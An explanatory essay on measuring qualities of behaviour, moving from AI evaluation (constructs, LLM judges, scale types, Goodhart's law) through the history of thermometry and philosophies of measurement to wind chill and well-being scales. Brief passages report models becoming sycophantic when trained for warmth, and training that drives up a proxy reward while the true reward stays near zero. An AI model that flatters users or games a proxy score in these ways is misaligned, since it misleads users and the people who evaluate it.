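# Whether quantitative measurement captures the qualities of behaviour that matter to people

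## What it means to measure a quality of behaviour

AI evaluation tests how AI systems behave, usually producing a number. Developers use these numbers to choose between versions of a model, steer its training and decide whether to release it, and customers use them to compare products. Some of the numbers describe skills, such as the share of a set of mathematics problems that a model solves. Others are named after a quality, such as honesty, usefulness or safety. A quality is a feature of behaviour that people notice and care about before anyone measures it. A metric is a rule that turns observed behaviour into a number. A benchmark combines a metric with a fixed set of tasks, so that people can compare models by running them through the same tests.

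A score can be named after a quality without capturing it. For example, almost everyone recognises considerateness in a chatbot's answers, but it has no unit. Suppose a woman writes that her father died on Sunday and that she needs an email telling her manager a report will be late. Most people could say which of two answers to her was more considerate. Getting from that judgement to the statement "model A is more considerate than model B" takes five steps, and each can lose part of the quality. Somebody has to define considerateness (the construct), choose situations in which to test it (the task), set a rule for scoring the answers (the metric), combine the results (the score) and word a conclusion (the claim).

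Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe much the same chain in *Position*, which they take from the social sciences. They mainly complain that AI researchers often jump from a loose everyday idea straight to an instrument for measuring it, so nobody can tell exactly what the instrument measures.

### From the concern to a construct

A construct is the concept a measure is meant to measure, stated explicitly enough to test. Politeness is an obvious candidate for considerateness. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), a paper on the behaviour of language models, *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) being typical here, defines

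 impoliteness as disrespectful, curt or overly direct language, and lists condescension and a lack of pleasantries among its signs. That is a workable definition of rudeness. It fits considerateness badly, as the complaints of real users show.

For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked employees of a large technology company to bring their own problems to a chatbot over about four weeks and rate every reply for empathy; 109 people finished the study. One participant, worried about several projects at once, got seven productivity tips, wrote back that this was overwhelming, and received an apology followed by three more tips. The participant rated that reply "poor" and called its empathy superficial. Another, heartbroken about suing a sister, got a courteous message in which the chatbot apologised for being unable to help and recommended talking to a professional or a trusted person.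 Neither reply was rude, and both would probably pass a test of politeness.

Warmth is another candidate, but it has a different defect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic, meaning more willing to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. For example, it is warm to assure the bereaved woman that her manager will surely understand, but doing so may leave her worse off.

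Considerateness can also be owed to people outside the conversation, and a construct that covers only the user's feelings leaves them out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined conversations about personal conflicts and found that a sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often than a non-sycophantic one did, and prompted the user to consider that person's view much less often.

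Suh and colleagues defined empathy along seven dimensions, including understanding the user's feelings, responding appropriately and remembering earlier details. They worded all seven as behaviour a user can observe, and chose not to address whether a chatbot feels anything. Other people might define empathy differently. Wallach and colleagues argue that an explicit definition lets users and others with a stake in the result object to the definition before anyone builds an instrument based on it.

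### Tasks, and where the numbers come from

A task can measure a quality only if it gives that quality a chance to appear. Conversations in the study by Suh and colleagues averaged ten turns. One participant had to give four rounds of feedback before the chatbot produced a usable training plan, and another felt heard because the chatbot recalled a detail about shorter dog walks. Neither experience could occur in a benchmark of single questions. The choice of situations also matters, since participants thought empathy was relevant to only 45.9% of the turns.

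Evaluators can turn answers into numbers in several ways. Exact-match benchmarks compare each answer with a stored correct one and report the percentage that match. This works for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but many different replies to a bereaved woman could be considerate. To measure a quality like considerateness as simply, a researcher has to count a proxy, something easier to observe that is measured in its place. One example is whether a reply about a quarrel mentions the other person involved.

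Human raters score an answer on a scale. They may be the users themselves, as in SENSE-7, but more often they are outsiders reading a transcript. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing search systems, reserves the word "gold" for judgements by someone who needed the information and knows the topic. Outsiders cost less and can judge far more material, but they are rating an experience they didn't have.

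In a pairwise vote, a rater picks the better of two answers. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), for instance, contains a rubric for deciding which of two replies better suits the user's emotional state. A vote ranks the two answers but doesn't measure how good either one is, so the winner may still be very bad.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. The paper with the definition of impoliteness uses one and instructs it to return only a number from 0 to 100. The performance of such judges depends on whose opinion they have to match. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts, crowdworkers and language models assess 200 conversations in which one party shares a personal problem and the other offers support. They measured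 agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and an LLM judge.

Suh and colleagues set a harder test, in which a language model had to reproduce the ratings of the people who had held the conversations. It chose the correct level out of five 48.7% of the time, a result they call encouraging. Answering "very good", the top level, every time would have scored 46.7%, because 314 of the 672 conversations belonged there. The model's rankings were somewhat informative, with a rank correlation of 0.369, where 1 would mean the same order as the users'. The two studies used different models and different conversations, so the comparison is loose. Still, a judge with only the transcript has to guess what the user was hoping for.

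In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a system to different users, normally at random, and compares whether they return, how long they stay and what they click. This records real behaviour on a large scale, but the behaviour is again a proxy. If the bereaved woman never comes back, the answer may have hurt her, or she may have got the email she wanted.

### What the arithmetic means

Evaluators usually add up or average these results, and whether they may do so depends on the scale type, meaning what a number's arithmetic means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard classification, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens:

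| Scale type | What the numbers express | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Membership of a class, with no order | Tone labels such as "neutral" or "patronising", numbered 1 to 4 |
| Ordinal | Order only | Agreement with a statement, from 1 to 7 |
| Interval | Order and equal steps | Degrees Celsius: 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because the zero is arbitrary |
| Ratio | Equal steps and a true zero | Length: four metres is twice two metres |

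The tone labels come from *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), where an LLM judge must choose exactly one for each answer. Averaging numbers assigned to these labels would be meaningless. Temperature scales with equal steps have their own history, and philosophers still disagree about what measurement is.

Ratings of considerateness are ordinal unless someone shows otherwise. An ordinal scale records only order, so which model has the higher average can depend on the numbers used to label the scale. Suppose two users each give model A a 3 on a five-point scale, and give model B a 1 and a 4. A averages 3 and B averages 2.5. Relabelling the five points as 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 preserves their order, but B then averages 4.5 while A still averages 3, even though the users' judgements are the same.

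Averages also hide bad cases. Nine replies rated 5 and one rated 1 average 4.6, which is higher than ten replies rated 4. In SENSE-7, conversations with at least one reply that the user rated poor got an overall empathy rating about 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after allowing for the model and the user's characteristics. That doesn't prove that one bad reply lowered the rating, since some of those conversations may have gone badly throughout. Results can also depend on the unit of aggregation. Thomas and colleagues report that the results of A/B tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing differed by 20% depending on whether analysts aggregated them by interaction, session or person.

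### From the score to a claim

The conclusions a score can support depend on its reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct it is named after.

A measure can be reliable without being valid. A metric for considerateness might count apologies and expressions of sympathy. Suppose one answer to the bereaved woman contains four of these and a seven-point plan for managing deadlines, while another contains one, followed by a short email she can send as it stands. If the metric is run three times, it scores the plan 4 and the email 1 each time, so it is perfectly reliable. But if the woman herself would give the plan 2 out of 5 and the email 5, the metric ranks them in the wrong order every time. An unreliable measure is less likely to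 mislead because the problem is easier to notice. If the same answer scores 5 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, the score cannot support much of a claim about anything.

Reliability tends to be highest for qualities that are easy to see. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (a kappa of 0.77) and much less on whether it demonstrated understanding (0.43). An evaluator who keeps only the items with high agreement will end up measuring whether replies give advice rather than whether they demonstrate understanding.

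Close agreement among a measure's parts is also only limited evidence that it measures what it is meant to. The seven empathy ratings that users gave at the end of each SENSE-7 conversation were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for this, was 0.94 out of 1). Suh and colleagues suggest that the seven may reflect one underlying construct. Users may also have formed a general impression and based all seven ratings on it. Researchers look for further evidence of validity by checking, for example, whether a score agrees with other measures of the same thing and differs from measures of something else, though they disagree about how much evidence is enough.

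A careful study can most easily go wrong in how it words its claim. In SENSE-7, a version of GPT-4 with instructions to be more empathic earned higher ratings than the three other systems. That result supports a claim about how employees of one technology company perceived particular models in English conversations, but not the claim that "GPT-4 is considerate". Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, make the same point about an "11% hallucination rate", a figure for how often a model makes things up. They note that such numbers rarely come with an explanation of 11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions.

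### When the score becomes a target

Developers also train models to score well on the measures used to assess them. When a measure becomes a target in this way, it tends to stop tracking what people chose it to track. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small worked example. A model can give three answers to a prompt, with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the last only 2% of the time. The proxy score is 60% acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature, on which the answers have 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. (For considerateness, the feature might be the number of apologies.) The proxy scores are therefore:

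- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48
- 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64

While the model answers as it always has, the proxy is a good guide to acceptability, with a correlation of about 0.88. Training the model to maximise the proxy, however, will move it towards the least acceptable answer, the one with 0.64. Something similar happens in real training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models for legal reasoning, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 over the second half of training while the true reward averaged 0.03.

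### Three claims about what numbers miss

The complaint that numbers miss what matters can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The claim that measurement misses qualities that matter to people may refer to the particular metrics now in use, in which case it can be true of one metric and false of another. Schwartz and Waters give the example of keyword-matching safety filters, which treat "self-harm" the same way in a public health campaign as in a message from someone in crisis.

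It may mean, more hopefully, that better metrics would capture what the present ones omit. Schwartz and Waters assume this, and their programme of large trials is meant to make the variety of real use measurable. A reader could accept their account of current metrics and still doubt that better ones would succeed, perhaps because good measurement is too expensive, or because training would make each new metric unreliable, as it did the last one.

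Or it may mean that some qualities cannot be expressed in numbers without loss, however good the metric. Thomas and colleagues discuss a version of this view held by Zobel, another researcher in their field, that the gap between a proxy and a qualitative aim cannot be closed. They call it a reasonable hypothesis and ask how small a gap would be small enough. That is a fair question, because a number may leave something out and still serve its purpose, though it may also leave out what people cared about.

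Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another. When a benchmark fails, that is evidence against that benchmark, but a better one may still be possible. A new measure that detects what an old one missed supports the case for better metrics, but there may still be something that no measure can capture. The long scientific effort to measure temperature and well-being is mainly evidence about what numbers can express at all. A chatbot update that scored well but behaved badly is first evidence about the metrics its developer was using. And when a number turns out to be right and people's impressions wrong, the disagreement is not evidence that the number missed a quality.

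## Temperature: from a felt quality to a number

Aristotle listed hotness among the qualities, along with justice, health and paleness, and distinguished these from quantities such as lines, numbers and times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement, he thought qualities come in degrees but equality doesn't apply to them. One face can be paler than another, for example. Quantities can be equal but don't come in degrees, so two planks can both be four feet long, but neither can be more four-foot than the other. Hotness as people feel it fits his description of a quality well. Someone with a hand in each of two baths can usually tell which is hotter, but not by how much.

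Hotness now has a unit, equal steps and a true zero. Justice and health have not come nearly as far, so temperature is about the best case there is for capturing a felt quality in a number. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how this happened in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo (2026) concludes from Chang's book that scientists had to achieve measurement before it could become routine.

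### Fixed points

To put numbers on a thermometer, its maker needs at least two states of heat that recur reliably. The temperature of boiling water, an obvious candidate, turned out to vary. When the Royal Society in London appointed a committee on thermometry in 1776, the boiling points marked on the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Air pressure explained some of this variation, but the way the water boiled also seemed to matter.

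Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, suspected that dissolved air made water's boiling point unreliable. He shook a flask of water for four weeks to drive the air out. The airless water then reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively, so purifying the water had made it a worse standard. Experimenters eventually got a steadier point by holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, at a set pressure and in a suitable vessel. It took deliberate work to produce a boiling point exact enough to anchor a temperature scale.

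### Testing a thermometer without a thermometer

Two fixed points set where a scale reads 0 and 100, but not the values in between. The simplest method is to divide the distance between them into a hundred equal parts, which assumes that the liquid in the tube expands evenly. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. The readings below come from Chang's book, as reported in *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides. Each row shows three thermometers in the same conditions.

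| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids can expand evenly with temperature. To find out which, an experimenter would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, and that requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning to do with laws. An experimenter infers a quantity X that nobody can observe directly, such as temperature, from an observable quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference relies on a law, X = f(Y). Testing the law requires values of both X and Y, but the only way to get values of X is to use the law.

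De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts at the freezing and boiling points, mixed in an insulated vessel, should reach a temperature exactly halfway between them. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, halfway was 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that the same amount of heat warms cold water and hot water by the same number of degrees. The chemist John Dalton denied this and argued that the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy defended a rival theory of heat, which implied that they must be colder. Settling the disagreement would have required a thermometer they could all trust.

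In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test of "comparability". When his air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 °C and one made with another read 354 °C. Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled two with air at quite different densities, and their readings stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 °C.

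The test counted against mercury at high temperatures without assuming any theory of heat. It didn't prove that air expands evenly, since thermometers of one type can agree with each other and all be wrong, just as a score can be reliable without being valid. Gases also didn't all behave alike. At about 320 °C, a thermometer filled with a sulphur compound read nearly 3 degrees lower than one filled with air. Regnault also used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes, but the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly change the result.

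### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that depended on no particular substance. He found a way to define one in the French engineer Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot had imagined a perfect engine, free of friction and other losses, that takes in heat at a hot place, gives off heat at a cold one and does work in the process. The work it gets from a unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures, so it is the same whether the engine runs on steam or air.

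In 1848 Thomson proposed to make all degrees equal in the sense that a unit of heat descending by one degree, anywhere on the scale, would yield the same work. The resulting numbers were rather different from the familiar ones. According to the slides on a later chapter of Chang's book in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, 200 °C on the air thermometer came out at about 180 on Thomson's scale. He then became convinced by the work of James Joule that engines turn heat into work, which Carnot's theory had not allowed for, and in 1854 he proposed a different definition:

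T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat that a perfect engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives off at T₂. If such an engine takes in 373 units of heat from boiling water and gives off 273 to melting ice, the two temperatures are in the ratio 373 to 273. Setting the difference between them at 100 degrees means that ice melts at 273 and water boils at 373, and zero is no longer an arbitrary point.

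Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Joule and Thomson had to connect this definition to real instruments. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the absolute temperature exactly, and the gas would stay at the same temperature when it flowed through a narrow opening. Real gases change temperature slightly as they flow through. Joule and Thomson measured this change and used it to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. The correction was less than half a degree between 0 and 300 °C.

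Their calculation is also circular, because it uses air-thermometer readings to correct the air thermometer. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier treated it as a series of approximations. They assumed that the air thermometer was nearly right, used it to estimate how far real gases depart from the ideal, corrected the thermometer, and could then repeat the procedure. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which scientists use inherited standards they cannot fully justify to obtain results that correct those standards. As he acknowledges, nothing guarantees in advance that the corrections will keep getting smaller, so scientists have to check this for every gas.

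### Five accounts of measurement

Philosophers disagree about what Regnault and Thomson had achieved. According to the **representational theory of measurement**, measuring maps observed relations among things onto relations among numbers. A researcher lists the relations, defines the mapping and proves which features of the numbers carry information. For felt hotness, the relation is "hotter than" and the mapping gives the hotter body the larger number, so only the order of the numbers carries information.

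A temperature scale with equal steps requires more than ranking temperatures from colder to warmer. Lengths are easy to put on such a scale because laying two rods end to end corresponds to adding two numbers, but pouring together two cups of water at 50 °C does not make water at 100 °C. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved that equal-step scales can be constructed without this kind of addition. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas jointly affect its volume. If the order of the volumes meets certain conditions, that order is enough to construct equal-step scales for both temperature and pressure, without a prior way to measure volume. One condition is that if a warmer state gives a larger volume at one pressure, it does so at every pressure.

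The mathematics is sound, but the theory assumes much of what thermometry had to establish. It starts from relations that people can already observe, and includes little about how anyone builds and calibrates an instrument or corrects its errors. De Luc and Dalton were arguing about which temperature differences were equal, something they could not simply observe.

**Operationalism** is the view that a quantity concept means nothing beyond the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed it in 1927. He had good reason to worry about procedures, because his laboratory reached pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, and he had to invent new ways to measure them. Strictly applied, his view removes the circle, because temperature measured by a mercury thermometer and temperature measured by an air thermometer become different quantities, and neither needs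 checking against anything else.

*Operationalism* (2009), Chang's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the objection that if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure is automatically valid. On that view, Regnault could not have found anything wrong with mercury thermometers, because each kind of glass would define its own temperature. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that such concepts would multiply endlessly, whereas science aims for a simple and unified account of what people observe. He also thought that scientific progress often requires changing the procedure attached to a concept, as happened when gas thermometers replaced mercury ones as the standard.

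Bridgman's partial answer was to let scientists keep a single name where two procedures give the same numbers, provided they checked for agreement rather than assuming it. This is good advice for anyone comparing two tests with the same name. But as a theory of what "temperature" means, operationalism cannot explain why Regnault took the trouble to compare thermometers.

**Conventionalism** gives concepts a larger role but denies that nature alone settles how to apply them. In *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach accepted that thermal states exist in nature, but argued that the numbers rest on three arbitrary choices: the use of volume as the sign of heat, the substance that expands, and the rule that connects volumes with numbers. In his view, it makes no sense to ask which liquid "really" expands evenly, because equal steps of temperature are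 undefined until someone chooses a standard.

Mach compared two temperature scales. On the familiar one, a gas at constant volume loses 1/273 of its pressure at the melting point of ice with each degree of cooling. Its pressure would therefore reach zero at −273 °C, and people concluded that nothing could be colder. Dalton had used a different scale, on which the temperature falls ten degrees whenever the pressure drops by a factor of 1.0179. On that scale, the temperature can keep falling indefinitely without the pressure reaching zero. A lowest number on a scale therefore doesn't prove that there is a lowest state of heat. Mach thought only experience could show whether there is one.

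Conventionalism doesn't explain well why temperature standards improved. Physicists chose and replaced standards on evidence. If the standard were purely a matter of choice, mercury would have done as well as air, and physicists would have had no reason to keep correcting the air thermometer. Thomson's two definitions fit Mach's view better. Both were independent of any substance, and Thomson called the assumption behind the later one "more convenient" because it brought his numbers close to those of the air thermometer.

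**Measurement realism** is the view that measuring estimates a property that exists independently of the procedure. Realists can easily define error as the difference between the measured value and the real one, and explain why newer instruments tend to be more accurate. They can also explain why different methods agree. In the nineteenth century, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device made of bismuth and copper. Granados Mateo reports that the results converged at around −40 °C. A realist would say that all the instruments were responding to the same real temperature.

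Regnault's test makes sense only under a similar assumption, that a body has no more than one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks neither logic nor experience can prove it.

The usual objection is that nobody has access to the real value. Scientists can only compare one imperfect measurement with another, and a shared bias could make all the measurements agree on a wrong value. The philosopher Paul Teller goes further, arguing that the quantities physicists normally measure have no exact values. The speed of sound in air would have an exact value only if the air were perfectly uniform in composition, temperature and pressure, and no such air exists. The same could be said of the temperature of a room, because the air is warmer near the ceiling.

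On a **model-based account**, a measurement result is a value assigned within a model of the measuring process. Eran Tal and several other philosophers have developed this approach since the early 2000s, largely by studying how standards laboratories work. They distinguish an instrument's indication from the outcome of the measurement. If a thermometer by a window shows 24, that is the indication. The outcome might be "The air in this room is at 21 °C, give or take a degree", and reaching it requires an assumption about the sunlight falling on the bulb. A different assumption can lead to a different outcome from the same indication. A good set of outcomes fits what people already know about the quantity and stays consistent across instruments, surroundings and models.

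This account describes the actual work of Joule, Thomson and Callendar more closely than the other four do. It also lets scientists speak of accuracy without knowing true values, because accuracy here means that the values they could reasonably assign, given their evidence, are close together. But shared bias is still a worry, because models built on the same mistaken assumption will agree with each other. The account also requires a good deal of background knowledge, which physicists had for heat by 1887 but would have had much less of in 1776.

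### Where instrumentalism fits

Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for prediction and action, to be judged by how well they serve those purposes, not by whether they describe hidden reality. Applied to measurement, it treats a number as a description that people produce for a practical end. It offers a standard for judging measurements rather than a sixth account of how thermometers work, so an instrumentalist can borrow from most of the accounts above, using the representational theory to learn which arithmetic is safe, or the model-based account to see which assumptions a number depends on. Instrumentalism is easy to confuse with operationalism, but an instrumentalist can call a measuring procedure bad when it fails to serve its purpose, whereas an operationalist has no grounds for calling any procedure bad.

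The French physicist Pierre Duhem is the classic, if reluctant, source for instrumentalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* describes how his early work treated physical theory as little more than an aid to memory, which summarises and classifies facts with symbols. Roger Ariew and Peter Barker, who edited Duhem's *Essays in the History and Philosophy of Science* (1996), explain in their introduction that he considered theoretical propositions "convenient" or "inconvenient" instead of true or false. But he also believed that physics was moving towards a "natural classification" that would finally match the order of nature, so he was an instrumentalist about present theories but not about the theory physics would eventually reach.

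Duhem also saw why De Luc's test could not be decisive. An experiment in physics tests a whole group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. De Luc blamed the alcohol and the water in his thermometers, while Dalton blamed the assumption about heat.

Mach wrote that a temperature works like an inventory number. It lets people recognise a thermal state, find it again and know which other states it lies between. He thought physicists who looked for a "real" temperature behind the readings had mistaken a useful symbol for a thing. In his view, they needed only a scale that anyone could construct accurately and compare with anyone else's.

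In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), which draws on Bridgman, the American philosopher John Dewey argued that the objects of science are no more real than the things of everyday life. Water as H₂O is no more real than the water people drink and wash in. The formula describes how water is connected with other things, which gives people more control over it. A bath's temperature, such as 39 °C, likewise leaves out what the bath feels like. On Dewey's view, the number is meant to help someone run another bath that feels the same, and it fails only if it doesn't do that.

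Using usefulness as the standard risks letting almost any number pass, and philosophers of measurement disagree about how much more to require. S. S. Stevens, who classified the scale types, required very little. He counted any consistent, non-random assignment of numbers as measurement, and thought scientists could adopt a scale because it was useful for describing their data. For instance, he justified using a ratio scale for people's sensations of sound partly on the grounds that their reports then fitted a simple equation, loudness = volume × density. Defenders of the representational theory object that the numbers must correspond to relations that somebody has observed, and that a simple equation cannot replace those observations. By Stevens's definition, even the water thermometer in the table measures temperature, since its maker applied a consistent rule, so he could have rejected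 it only for being less useful.

Bas van Fraassen is not a realist about unobservable things, but he still requires a theory to be empirically grounded. For every quantity that matters in the theory, there must be conditions in which measurements can determine its value, and different ways of determining it must agree. The methods may rely on the theory itself, as Joule and Thomson's did. This requirement is a useful check on Stevens, because it exposes a proposed quantity to results that could count against it. Agreement between methods shows that a number is well grounded, but the number may still be of no use to the person who has to act on it.

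### Does usefulness need explaining?

Realists object that a scientific theory is useful for the same reason a map is, because it resembles what it describes. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that unless theories are at least roughly true, the success of science would be a miracle. Temperature seems to be a strong example. Thomson based a temperature scale on the work done by imaginary engines, and it agreed to within half a degree with a thermometer that depends on the expansion of air. Mach himself noticed that temperature numbers served purposes nobody had designed them for, but he attributed this to "several fortunate circumstances", which a realist will want explained.

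Instrumentalists can point out that false theories were useful too. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that heat is a fluid called caloric, whose particles repel one another. He took the pressure of a gas to be P = K₁ρ²c² and its temperature to be T = K₂ρc², where ρ is the density of the gas, c is the amount of free caloric in each molecule, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. Together these give P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. For a fixed amount of gas, density is inversely proportional to volume, so pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. This is the ideal gas law, which students still learn even though caloric does not exist. Thomson's scale of 1848 also relied on a false theory, in which heat passes through an engine without any of it turning into work.

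Van Fraassen gives a different reply, that scientists throw away theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the ones they keep are successful. Much the same happened to instruments, which will agree with each other if scientists discard the ones that don't. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. According to Chang, as quoted by NYU, each of those methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

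This explains why the surviving methods agree where people have already compared them, but not why a new method, based on different physics, should agree with them the first time anyone tries it. On that point the realist has the better argument, at least for temperature, where such agreement has been common. The argument gives good reason to believe that thermal states exist, which Mach had granted, and that they have a definite order and structure. But it doesn't show that any one scale is the natural one, or that temperature is the number somebody needs. It also doesn't support a quantity that has only one method of measurement, and many scores for AI systems have only one.

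### Wind chill

When the air is −10 °C and the wind is blowing at 30 km/h, a dry thermometer accurately reads −10 °C both in the wind and in the shelter of a wall. Someone about to go for a walk wants to know how cold it will feel, and the two places feel very different. Moving air carries away the warm layer next to the skin, so a bare face loses heat much faster in the wind.

Weather services in Canada and the United States therefore publish a second number. Since 2001 they have used this formula, here in its metric form:

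W = 13.12 + 0.6215T − 11.37V^0.16 + 0.3965TV^0.16

T is the air temperature in degrees Celsius and V is the wind speed in kilometres per hour, measured at the standard height of ten metres. For this walk, V^0.16 is about 1.723, so:

W = 13.12 − 6.22 − 19.59 − 6.83 ≈ −19.5

Forecasters would round this to −20. Because the exponent is small, each extra km/h of wind lowers the index by less than the one before. At 60 km/h the index would be about −23, only three degrees lower.

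The wind chill index gives the temperature at which a walking adult's face would lose heat as fast in nearly still air as it does in the actual wind. When the index is −20 °C and the air is at −10, nothing outdoors is at −20, and nothing dry will cool below −10 however long the wind blows on it. The index's designers tested their model of heat flow from a face on twelve volunteers, who walked on a treadmill in a refrigerated wind tunnel with sensors on their skin. A realist can fairly say that the heat loss is real, but the number depends on whose heat loss the index describes. The designers chose an adult walking into the wind because the index was meant for people like that.

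The previous index came from experiments in Antarctica, where Paul Siple and Charles Passel timed how long water in a small plastic cylinder took to freeze. Its Canadian version would have given about −27 for the same weather. The weather services replaced it because it exaggerated the danger to people, although a strict operationalist would regard the old and new indices as two different quantities, neither of them wrong.

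The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that a model should be judged by its adequacy for a particular purpose, which depends on who will use it, how and in what circumstances, as well as on how well it represents its subject. The wind chill index is more adequate than the thermometer for deciding whether to wear a scarf, but less adequate for deciding whether a puddle will freeze. At an air temperature of 2 °C, a strong wind can push the index well below zero while the puddle stays liquid. People find the index easy to read because it looks like a temperature, but they may also mistake it for one, and on Parker's view that counts in judging it too.

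Adequacy for a purpose is a stricter test than general usefulness, because we have to state the purpose and can then check whether the number serves it. The wind chill index only partly passes this test. Its formula leaves out sunshine and wet clothes, and it assumes an adult who keeps moving, so anyone waiting at a bus stop with a small child has to adjust for the difference.

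## Well-being scales: measuring something people value

Like felt hotness, well-being is something people notice but have no unit for. Most of us can say whether our life is going better than last year, but not by how much. Unlike hotness, well-being is good by definition, so researchers who measure it have to take a position on what makes a life go well, which physicists didn't have to do to build thermometers.

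### Two questionnaires

In the shortest common measure, people answer a single question about how satisfied they are with their life overall, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). This takes a few seconds, so large surveys can include it. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks hundreds of thousands of people such questions (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022, *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*).

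The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, roughly: my life is close to ideal; its conditions are excellent; I am satisfied with it; I have the important things I wanted; and I would change almost nothing if I could live it again. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the researcher adds up the ratings. Someone who answers 5 every time scores 25, as does someone who answers 6, 6, 6, 5 and 2, perhaps giving the 2 because of one great regret.

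Psychologists prefer to ask several questions because random errors partly cancel out, making the total more reliable. A bias that pushes all five answers the same way doesn't cancel out. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2019), a blog post, suggests that much of the stable variation in scores could be halo bias, in which a person's general outlook colours every answer. Diener's team had found a correlation of only 0.02 between scores and a test of whether people describe themselves in a socially desirable way. The post argues that this test measures agreeableness and conscientiousness, so the result doesn't rule out halo bias.

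The five-item scale and single questions also rank people somewhat differently. According to Replication Index, the scale correlated with two older single questions at between 0.62 and 0.68 in the 1985 research.

### When the thing measured is a value

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova describes three conceptions of well-being that psychologists use. The first is a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions. The second is a person's own judgement that their life is going well, which both questionnaires are meant to record. The third is good functioning, including competence, relationships and a sense of meaning.

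The choice between measuring life satisfaction and measuring emotions limits what a study can find. Psychologists who use life-satisfaction questionnaires will miss a constant complainer who is doing well, and those who measure only emotions will miss a tortured artist who is doing well, however much she endorses her life. The choice can also change the answer to a policy question. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that emotional well-being does keep rising with income, so that contrast is in dispute, but the two measures may still disagree.

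Alexandrova calls a statement such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" a **mixed claim**, meaning an empirical hypothesis about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with higher blood pressure" is not a mixed claim. Two people could accept every figure in a commuting study and still disagree about the well-being claim, because one thinks well-being is satisfaction and the other thinks it is good functioning. "Model A is more considerate than model B" is also a mixed claim.

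Physicists could prefer air thermometers to mercury ones because air thermometers agreed with one another. Researchers cannot decide whether well-being is pleasure or satisfaction by checking whether questionnaires agree, since a scale for each could be perfectly consistent. Their choice also affects whose lives count as better or worse, unlike the choice between air and mercury.

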